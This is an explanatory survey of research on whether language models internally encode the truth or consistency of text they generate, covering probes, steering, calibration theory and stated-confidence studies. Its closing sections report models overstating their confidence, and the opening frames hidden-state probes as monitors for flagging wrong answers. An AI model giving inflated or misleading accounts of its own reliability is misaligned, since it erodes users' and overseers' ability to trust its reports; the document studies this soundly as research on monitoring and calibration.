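# Whether language models carry internal signals about the consistency or truth of text they have just generated

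## What an internal signal about generated text would be

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. For each prediction, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and the output reveals only a little of the information they contain. Some of the remaining information may indicate whether an answer the model has just produced is true, whether it follows from a document in the prompt, or whether the model would have given it without interference. If so, a monitor with access to these numbers could flag a wrong answer that reads as smoothly as a right one.

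In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) traces the later literature on predicting correctness back to that work. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell took a different approach, training a small classifier on a model's internal numbers to separate true statements from false ones. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) applied such classifiers to summaries, dialogue turns and restaurant descriptions that the model Llama-2-13B had written from source material in its prompt. Nearly all of this research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because only the developer can see the internal numbers of other models. Most of the models studied have between 1 and 70 billion parameters,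 well short of the strongest systems now in use.

### How a model writes and rereads

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 152,000 of them in Qwen3-1.7B, the small model that Kazei studied most closely). A decoding rule then picks one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the end of the text, and the model computes its next prediction with that token as part of the input. If $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps,

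$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which is the factorisation in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) with a prompt added.

Inside the model, each token position starts as a vector, a list of numbers that stands for the token, and passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the work of layer $\ell$ as two additions:

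$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step (Attn) brings in information from other positions, and the second step (MLP) transforms the result at each position separately. Because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, much of what an early layer computed can remain in it through the last layer. A matrix then turns the last layer's hidden state at the final position into scores for all possible next tokens, which determine their probabilities.

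In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a hidden state in the middle of an answer cannot reflect how the answer ends. The choice of position therefore limits what a signal could be about. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), a study of answers in mixed Hindi and English, follows the usual practice of taking hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before any answer exists, and at the last token of the answer. Other experiments use the post-answer token, which is the first token after the answer is complete and is often a line break. The hidden state there can draw on the whole answer.

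This loop keeps no separate record of where a token came from. The hidden states are a fixed function of the token sequence, so feeding the model the prompt and its finished answer reproduces the states it computed while writing that answer. This procedure is called forced decoding, or teacher forcing. CH-Wang and colleagues use it to reconstruct hidden states from stored text, and Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) note in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that it yields exactly the same representation at the post-answer token as generation does. The equivalence requires exactly the same prompt and an original run in which nobody altered the hidden states.

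So a signal about the model's "own" text may be a signal about text in general, whoever wrote it. CH-Wang and colleagues showed this directly by running responses written by Llama-2-13B through the 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and training classifiers on those models' hidden states. The classifiers found unsupported passages about as well as those trained on Llama-2-13B's own hidden states, with no statistically significant difference between the three models. The signal they detected therefore did not depend on the model having written the text.

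Two kinds of clue in the token sequence can still distinguish a model's own text. The first is the label that chat formats give each message to show its author's role. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical messages under the Assistant, User and System labels, and in 13 of 25 open-weight models the hidden states distinguished the Assistant version from the other two. The model had not necessarily written any of these messages, so this clue marks assigned authorship. The second clue is how well the text fits the model's own predictions. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and every model made its most confident next-token predictions while reading its own answers. An answer typed by a person would produce the same effect if it matched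 the model's answer token for token.

### One answer, three properties

Suppose a prompt contains this passage: "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. It opened to the public in 1899." The date is a misprint for 1889. The prompt then asks when the tower opened, and the model, without intervention, would follow the passage and write "1899".

| Answer in the model's turn | True in the world | Agrees with the passage | What the model would have written |
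|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1889 | Yes | No | No |
| 1925 | No | No | No |

The answers "1889" and "1925" can appear only if somebody inserted them or sampling drew an unlikely token. A prefill is text that someone else places in the model's turn as if the model had written it. On-policy text is text that the model generated itself in the current context.

The last column depends on the model. Another model might rely on what it learned in training instead of the passage and write "1889", which would swap that column's entries for "1889" and "1899" and leave the other columns unchanged. A model that samples could also give several answers, each with its own probability, so the column's yes or no is a simplification.

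An answer can also disagree with the passage in two ways. The answer "1889" contradicts it. If the model had added that the tower has three levels open to visitors, the addition would be true, but the passage would neither support nor contradict it. CH-Wang and colleagues count both as hallucinations, calling the contradiction intrinsic and the unsupported addition extrinsic. In their example of an extrinsic hallucination, a summary correctly describes the Nubian goat as a British breed, but this is an error because the article being summarized never mentions the breed's origin.

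These properties require different information. The input contains everything needed to compare an answer with the passage, and the model's own predictions are by definition available to it. But a model can track truth only as far as it has learned the relevant facts or learned to recognise what reliable text looks like. If every source in the training data gave 1899, there would be no obvious way for a hidden state to mark that date as wrong. A classifier that predicts "correct" with some success may therefore be detecting a related property, such as whether the model has stored anything at all about the tower. Many experiments also use questions without a passage, or passages without errors. In these cases the properties coincide, so the results cannot show which one the signal follows.

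### Probes, log-probabilities and AUROC

The usual instrument for reading hidden states is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from hidden states while the model itself stays fixed. They collect answers, label each as (say) true or false, record the hidden state $h$ at a chosen layer and position, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{p}(\text{true}) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

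comes out high for true answers and low for false ones. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Such a probe is linear: it measures how far $h$ extends along the single direction $w$. If true and false statements tend to separate along it, $w$ is a truth direction. More elaborate probes usually score higher, but Barez and colleagues advise against them where a simple one will do, because a flexible classifier may compute the property itself out of loosely related features instead of finding it in the hidden state.

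The main alternative to a probe is the log-probability, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to a token or an answer. If the model writes "1899" as two tokens, "18" and "99", with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the answer has probability 0.72 and log-probability −0.33, or about −0.16 per token. Log-probability takes no extra computation and carries some information about correctness. For Qwen3-1.7B on a set of 784 factual questions, Kazei found a mean per-token value of about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for the rest, but the two groups overlapped too much for it to be a usable predictor. This is partly because log-probability also depends on wording. In Kazei's data, the model's refusals to answer, which are fluent stock sentences, also got high probabilities.

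Most studies compare such scores by AUROC (also written AUC), the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three correct answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong answers scores of 0.6 and 0.2. It ranks the correct answer higher in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, failing only when 0.4 is compared with 0.6, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be high even when the scores are poor probabilities. With a cut-off at 0.5, this probe would classify only three of the five answers correctly.

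### Four tests

A high AUROC is compatible with very different states of affairs inside the model. Four questions separate them:

1. Can a probe read the signal from the hidden states, on examples outside its training set?
2. Does the signal add to what the output probabilities already show?
3. Does it concern the answer, or would the question or the wording alone yield it?
4. Does the model use it, so that a change in the signal changes what the model writes?

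Readability is the easiest of these to establish, but a probe with 2,048 inputs and a few hundred training examples can fit accidents of the data. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend a control task, which involves training the same probe on randomly assigned labels and checking how much better it does on the real ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe might have found it.

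A signal that a probe can read may add no information beyond the output probabilities. The model computes those probabilities from its last hidden state, so a probe there can partly reconstruct them, and it could score fairly well by doing only that. The baseline to beat is therefore well above an AUROC of 0.5 in some settings. On trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.75 for predicting whether answers by Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, were correct, using only the mean log-probability of the answer tokens.

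A signal that predicts whether an answer is correct need not be about the answer. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task on its first attempt, using only the hidden states at the last token of the prompt. The AUROC was 0.881, and it stayed at 0.842 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states. This signal is strong, but it is a forecast rather than a check on the code, because the model had not yet written any. A forecast can draw on information in the prompt, such as the difficulty of the task, which any competent reader could judge. How a solution is written is a similar confound. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found that on grade-school maths problems the length of a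 solution alone predicted its correctness with an AUROC of 0.687.

Hidden states hold a lot of information that the model never uses for its current task. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, showed three vision-language models pictures of coloured solids and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states recovered the colours, materials and number of the other objects almost perfectly, though nobody had asked about them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes between all the information that someone could decode from a representation and the part that later computation actually decodes.

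Finding out which internal information a model uses requires an intervention. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to the hidden states and watch how the output changes. In activation patching, they replace hidden states in one run with those from another. Kumaran and colleagues changed the confidence that Gemma 3 27B stated in its answers by steering at the post-answer token. At the next token, a probe could still read whether the answer was correct, but steering had no effect. Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar difference between two signals in Llama-3.1-70B, whose hidden states track both how uncertain the next prediction is and how surprising the latest token was. Steering along the uncertainty signal barely changed the model's uncertainty, while steering along the surprise signal raised and lowered it. The effect of removing a signal is harder to interpret, because a model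 whose behavior doesn't change may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

Kirin's main experiment shows that a single signal can pass some tests and fail others. It used synthetic logic questions and Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that, unusually, runs the same layers four times per token. A probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758. The log-probabilities of the same tokens gave only 0.515, so the signal was readable and went beyond the output probabilities. On 1,164 further questions, a predictor that combined the log-probabilities with simple facts about each question did about as well as the hidden states, which suggests that much of the signal reflected question difficulty. Difficulty can't explain all of it, because in 73 pairs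 of answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74% of the time. But a separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to judge the visible words did about as well, so much of the information was in the text itself. Kirin also tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers, by steering along directions taken from probes and by several other methods, and none of them worked.

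## Theory: why predicting the next word might require tracking truth

Kirin's result with a judge of the visible words illustrates a limit on every probe. A given model's hidden states cannot contain information about an answer that the text lacks, because the text and the model's weights (its learned parameters) determine every hidden state. This follows from the data processing inequality in information theory. If a function turns the text $X$ into a hidden state $h$, then $I(h;Y) \le I(X;Y)$ for any label $Y$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. A successful probe therefore shows that the model has made some of the information in the text easy to read.

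Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to measure ease of reading. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use and define

$$H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big], \qquad I_\mathcal{V}(X \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid X).$$

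The first quantity is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach when it sees $X$. The second, called V-information, is how much lower that loss is than the best the family can do without seeing $X$. V-information equals mutual information if the family contains every possible predictor. When the family is limited, computation can create usable information. For example, an encrypted message may fully determine an enemy's plans, but a reader who can't decrypt it can use it only after someone else has.

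For a linear probe, the family contains only linear predictors. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a hidden state can then have high mutual information with a property but low usable information, if it encodes the property in a highly nonlinear form. For example, suppose one number is +1 if a passage implies "yes" and −1 if it implies "no", a second number records the answer in the same way, and all four combinations are equally common. No linear probe on these two numbers can predict whether they agree with a lower average loss than a coin toss, so the usable information about agreement is zero. Once a layer has multiplied the two numbers, a linear probe can determine agreement from the product alone, and the usable information rises to $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The theoretical question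 is why training to predict text would lead a model to do this kind of computation for truth.

### A toy model that separates true from false

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. If so, judging whether the statements so far are true helps a model predict the next one.

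The saving is easy to work out in a small illustration. A text contains two statements, and half of all first statements are true. After a true one, the second is always correct. After a false one, the second is a random choice among ten options, one of which is correct. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first statement does best by giving the correct option a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 and each of the other nine 0.05. Its average loss on the second statement is

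$$-0.55 \ln 0.55 - 9 \times 0.05 \ln 0.05 \approx 1.68 \text{ nats}.$$

A model that tracks whether the first statement was true has no loss after a true one and a loss of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats after a false one, for an average of 1.15. Tracking truth therefore saves about 0.53 nats. With very many options, the saving would approach 0.69 nats. It shrinks as the mix of true and false texts becomes less even, falling to about 0.056 nats if 99% of texts are true.

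It is less clear how far real text behaves like this. Ravfogel and colleagues cite a set of 2,913 annotated news articles, in which two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. The label is not a close match for the hypothesis, because it marks events that the text says did not happen. If an article accurately reported that a meeting never took place, the meeting would still be labelled "certain-false".

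Their toy model is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, cut down to one attention layer. Each training example has four tokens: a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and its attribute $y'$, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. In the simplest version, attention averages evenly over the tokens so far, and the model learns only a matrix $W$ that determines what each token contributes to the average. After training, those contributions are roughly

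$$W e_x = -\alpha_1 e_x + \beta_1 u_{g(x)}, \qquad W e_y = \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)} - \beta_2 u_y.$$

Here $e$ is a token's direction as input, $u$ is its direction as output, $g(x)$ is the correct attribute of $x$, and the four coefficients are positive. The subject's contribution points towards its correct attribute and away from the subject itself. The attribute's contribution does the reverse: it points towards the subject that the attribute belongs to and away from the attribute. If the pair is true, the terms partly cancel, and the sum $\zeta$ of the two contributions is shorter than for a false pair:

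$$\|\zeta_{\text{true}}\|^2 = \|\zeta_{\text{false}}\|^2 - 2\alpha_1\alpha_2 - 2\beta_1\beta_2.$$

True and false pairs give vectors of different lengths at the first attribute, but Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear probe there can separate them at this stage. The model then normalises each vector, rescaling it to a fixed length. Because the vector is shorter after a true pair, any component that the pair does not affect, such as the marker for the token's position, is larger after rescaling than it would be after a false pair. If all four coefficients equal 1, the squared length of the whole vector at the first attribute is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false one, so the position marker becomes $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ or $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$, whatever the subject. A linear probe can detect this difference. The same rescaling at the next token makes the prediction of $y'$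 sharper after a true pair, so in this model the signal also affects the output.

A version with every parameter trainable learned in two phases when trained on 512 subjects with 99% of the examples true. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts, and it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even after a false first statement. The linear encoding of truth appeared abruptly at around batch 7,500, after about a million examples. At roughly the same time, the model became less certain of the correct attribute after false statements. The encoding took longer to appear with 99.9% true examples and never appeared with 100%. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two phases.

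Experiments on pretrained models support the incentive to track truth better than they support the toy model's circuit. Ravfogel and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on sentences about which language a person speaks. Putting two false sentences before the test sentence, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.6. Steering along the difference between the average hidden states for true and false sentences tended to raise it again. They also followed Pythia-6.9B through its public training checkpoints. At step 3,000, it completed 24% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true had an AUROC of 0.59. By the last checkpoint, accuracy was 88% and the AUROC was 0.83. But the two rose together for much of training, without the clean break seen in the toy model. The separation between true and false sentences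 built up gradually over many layers, and there was no evidence that normalisation created it.

### Frequent, consistent or true

In the toy data, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with its subject. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed that advantage by training transformers from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution as much probability as all the possible wrong ones combined, a 50% share. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a 59.0% share, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors followed one systematic false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at all four model sizes, falling below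 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

Krestnikov had suspected that models favour the truth because it is easier to compress, since one rule covers all the correct solutions while random errors must be memorised one by one. Two experiments failed to isolate that mechanism. The result for consistent errors also has an exception: the model favoured the correct rule over a different single false rule, with the correct answer getting 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Still, these results don't suggest that next-word prediction reliably filters out a falsehood that is as regular as the truth. A truth direction could therefore partly track what the training text presents as established.

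*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* tested a related problem, whether models confuse what is true with what sounds true. The 2026 study's prompts included examples of obviously true claims and obviously false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested models on surprising truths and common misconceptions, where a model that had learned only plausibility from the examples would do badly. Performance switched back and forth during pre-training instead of improving steadily, so more training on text didn't reliably favor truth over plausibility.

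### Entailment from sentence probabilities

Agreement between statements may be easier to learn than truth, since it requires no facts about the world. The logical form of agreement is entailment, where one statement must be true if another is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that under certain assumptions about speakers, sentence probabilities alone are enough to determine whether one sentence entails another.

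Their simplest speaker picks at random among the sentences they believe. Having said "I have two cats", this speaker is exactly as likely to add "I have a cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because anyone who believes the first believes the second. For such speakers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when $p(xy) = p(xx)$. A more realistic speaker, named Gricean after the philosopher Paul Grice, weighs the information in a sentence against the effort of saying it, and gains nothing by telling listeners what they can already infer. With $\bullet$ for the end of the text, the test becomes

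$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\bullet)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\bullet)}.$$

Each side compares the probability of adding $y$ with the probability of stopping. If the two sides are equal, $y$ is as redundant after $x$ as it is after itself. The theory requires speakers to be sincere but doesn't require their beliefs to be true, so a corpus full of shared mistakes would still show which sentences entail which others. According to an erratum to the proof, the test can give a false positive when two sentences nearly contradict each other.

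The proof concerns an ideal model, which has learned the probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimate that applying the test to four-word sentences by counting would take a corpus of about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3, and that ten-word sentences would take about $10^{17}$. A neural model can generalise beyond the sentences it was trained on, but the test depends on $p(yy)$, the probability of $y$ appearing twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare in real text that training does little to make the model's estimate accurate. Merrill and colleagues expected the test to work poorly on real models.

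Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, they had to reverse the score's sign because entailed sentences were more probable than the theory predicts. The reversed score identified entailment well above chance, and better language models generally did better. The original sign worked better for sentences whose entailment depends on "and" or "or", so reversing it doesn't fully fix the test.

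The reversal probably arises because the theory wrongly assumes that speakers avoid redundancy. In samples of books, news, reviews and other text, Merrill and colleagues found that at least about one sentence in a thousand follows from the sentences just before it, whereas speakers who avoid redundancy should produce fewer than one in ten thousand. People repeat themselves for emphasis, and they state conclusions after giving the reasons. Allowing for listeners who miss some sentences did not explain the reversal. Allowing for speakers who explain their conclusions might, but that account doesn't yet predict why "and" and "or" behave differently. Errors in the models' probability estimates could also have caused the reversal.

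These results show that a model's output probabilities respond to entailment. The model computes those probabilities from its hidden states, so the hidden states must differ in some way that produces this effect. Neither the proof nor the test implies that a linear probe could find that difference, or that a single signal covers all kinds of entailment.

### Calibrated confidence in whole answers

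Output probabilities could also carry a signal about truth by being calibrated, meaning that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Confidence in a whole answer is difficult to measure because the answer's probability is split among different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) groups answers by meaning and uses the probability of the most likely meaning as the model's confidence.

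They then ask why training on single tokens would calibrate this quantity. Suppose that on some set of questions a model has 70% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. Shifting probability away from every wording of its leading answer, until their total falls from 0.7 to 0.6, would lower its loss by

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats per question}.$$

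Training should find such an easy improvement. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The adjustment has to start with the first token, so before writing anything, the model needs an estimate of how likely it is to end up giving its leading answer. They also prove that if such estimates are available at every step, a small additional circuit can make the adjustment. The claim that training finds every easily learned improvement is still an assumption, with partial theoretical support.

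So the theory predicts that a model will be calibrated when it can forecast its own answers. It offers no guarantee after training on rewards or human preferences, because that training no longer minimises prediction loss. Nor does it offer one when a model reasons in writing before answering, because the model usually can't forecast where hard reasoning will end. More than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters fit this pattern. Nearly all base models (those trained only to predict text) were well calibrated when they answered directly, whatever their size. On maths problems they became underconfident when they reasoned first, and many models trained further for chat were overconfident. In a more direct test, Nakkiran and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes to predict the distribution of their own answers to maths questions. Models that could learn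 to do this better were also better calibrated.

The internal quantity in this theory is a forecast, made from the question alone, of what the model will answer. It need not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is 70% confident on every question and right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. The theory also makes no prediction about most current chat systems, because they have been trained further on rewards and often reason before answering.

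### Why the chosen answer looks best

Confidence of this kind comes from the same probabilities that produce the answer. Psychologists who study how people judge their own decisions call such accounts first-order. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, set out the consequences for a person who must say whether something is moving left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). The person receives noisy evidence $X$, with mean $d$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and answers "right" if $X > 0$. If both directions are equally likely beforehand, the probability that "right" is correct is

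$$P(d=1 \mid X) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2X/\sigma^2}}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $X = 0.5$, this is 0.73. Since the person says "right" only when $X$ is positive, confidence in the chosen answer never falls below 0.5. A person in this model could therefore never conclude that they had just made a mistake, though people often do.

One remedy is to add evidence after the decision. If a second sample of −1.5 arrives, the total is −1.0 and confidence in "right" drops to 0.12. Fleming and Daw call this the postdecisional model. In their more general second-order model, confidence depends on a separate sample correlated with the one behind the decision. The person also treats the action as evidence, much as if judging somebody else's choice. The more strongly the two samples are correlated, the fewer errors the person can detect. If they are identical, the model becomes first-order again.

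All three models reproduce the finding that confidence often rises with the strength of the evidence when people are right and falls with it when they are wrong, so this pattern can't distinguish between them. Evidence that people detect their own errors rules out the simple first-order model. Evidence that the action itself affects confidence favors the second-order model over the postdecisional one, and in an anagram experiment that Fleming and Daw cite, people's confidence separated right from wrong decisions better when they gave it after deciding than before. The separate evaluation need not take place in a separate system. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012), a review of research on people, concludes that confidence and error monitoring both rely on further processing within the systems that made the decision.

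In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to language models, with log-probability as the first-order signal. Under greedy decoding, no alternative has a higher log-probability than the chosen token. Their inference that a first-order system cannot detect its errors is too strong when there are more than two possible answers. If a model gives "1899" a probability of 0.3 and seven other years 0.1 each, "1899" is more likely wrong than right by the model's own probabilities, even though no other year is more likely. A first-order signal can therefore indicate a likely error without identifying a better answer. If sampling had picked one of the other years, the same probabilities would also show that a better answer was available.

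In the second-order alternative, the model evaluates its finished answer at the post-answer token. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to recognition in human memory, since someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. If this account is right, a model's stated confidence should predict which errors it flags better than log-probability does, and hidden states at the post-answer token should predict this better still. Those hidden states should also predict which errors the model can correct. Their experiments on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B support all three predictions. However, outperforming log-probability does not by itself establish a second-order process. The postdecisional model predicts the same result, and the log-probability of the chosen tokens summarises only part of the information available when the language model chose them.

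It is an open question how separate such an evaluation can be from the answer, because the same weights produce both. The toy circuit of Ravfogel and colleagues compares an attribute in the text, such as a date, with the one the model has stored. It would flag a wrong date that someone inserted or that sampling picked by accident. But it would miss an error the model learned in training, because the stored date would contain the same error. To detect that error, the model would need other stored information that it retrieves from the finished answer but not from the question alone.

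## What models report about their own answers

The simplest way to look for a model's evaluation of its own answer is to ask for it. Asking requires no access to hidden states, so it also works on commercial systems that outsiders cannot probe. The model can be asked before it answers, which makes its reply a forecast, or afterwards, when it can also draw on the finished answer.

### P(True) and P(IK)

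Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied both versions on base models from Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. To ask about a finished answer, they sampled one from the model, then showed the model the question and the proposed answer in a new prompt and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to (A). The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, story completion, school maths problems and Python programming.

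P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt contained no worked examples. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right much more often than its answers overall. On short-answer tasks, results improved further when the prompt also listed five sampled answers to the same question. This list shows how often the model repeats an answer, so some of the gain may come from agreement among the samples.

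Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written the answers. A model's own mistakes are harder for it to detect, probably because whatever led it to a wrong answer also makes that answer look plausible on a second reading. The model has no record of having written the answer, so P(True) is its judgement of the text alone.

The model estimates P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and calculated the share that were right. They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict this share at the last token of the question. P(IK) is therefore a trained predictor, closer to a probe than to a verbal report. They also tried having the model state a percentage in words, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

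The table gives results for the 52-billion-parameter model. A question counts as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia only | Brier score | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score |
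|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, P(IK) ranked arithmetic questions very well but gave poor probabilities for them. On story completion, both its ranking and its probabilities were poor, with low scores for almost every question. It responded sensibly to some changes that were absent from its training. For example, its score for an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

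A model's estimate of the probability that it knows an answer, P(IK), might measure only how hard the question is for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, trained on different data. On 650 trivia questions that only A answered correctly, A's average P(IK) was 0.463 and B's was 0.409. On 826 questions that only B answered correctly, B's average was 0.477 and A's was 0.408. The scores therefore contained some information specific to each model. But when the researchers trained each model to predict what the other knew, B predicted A's knowledge as well as A did (an AUROC of 0.863 for both). A was somewhat worse than B at predicting B's knowledge (0.846 against 0.872). Most of the predictive power was therefore available to a different model reading the same question.

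### Stated confidence in recent models

Chat systems can state their confidence in an answer as a percentage. The theoretical argument for calibration no longer applies to these systems, because their developers train them further on rewards. Measurements from 2026 show large differences in calibration between models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. A quarter of them were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The rest covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation and recalling single words from well-known texts. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random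 and always stating 25%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good confidence estimates, so a low score alone doesn't show that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.827 × 0.173 ≈ 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The person, who was right 70.5% of the time, beat the equivalent baseline of 0.208 by much more. Part of the model's improvement could come from recognising which questions were unknowable, which it could do without checking its answers.

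More recent models can still be overconfident. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a 2026 audit of question answering by AI agents, GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98% for answers in its top confidence band, but about 82% of those answers were correct. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the audit's clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

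Forecasts about very hard problems were much further off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures from geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and to estimate its chance for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time.

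Yet the forecasts ranked the conjectures with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved six of the 26 it had rated at 70% or higher, and three of the other 61. That AUROC is imprecise (standard error roughly 0.1) because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. Still, the result suggests that a model can have useful information about which problems it will solve while greatly overstating its chances on all of them.

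Stated confidence can also fail to rank correct answers above wrong ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on the narrow task in its title. For five of them, stated confidence either was unrelated to correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a confidence score was better evidence of which model had given it than of whether the answer was right.

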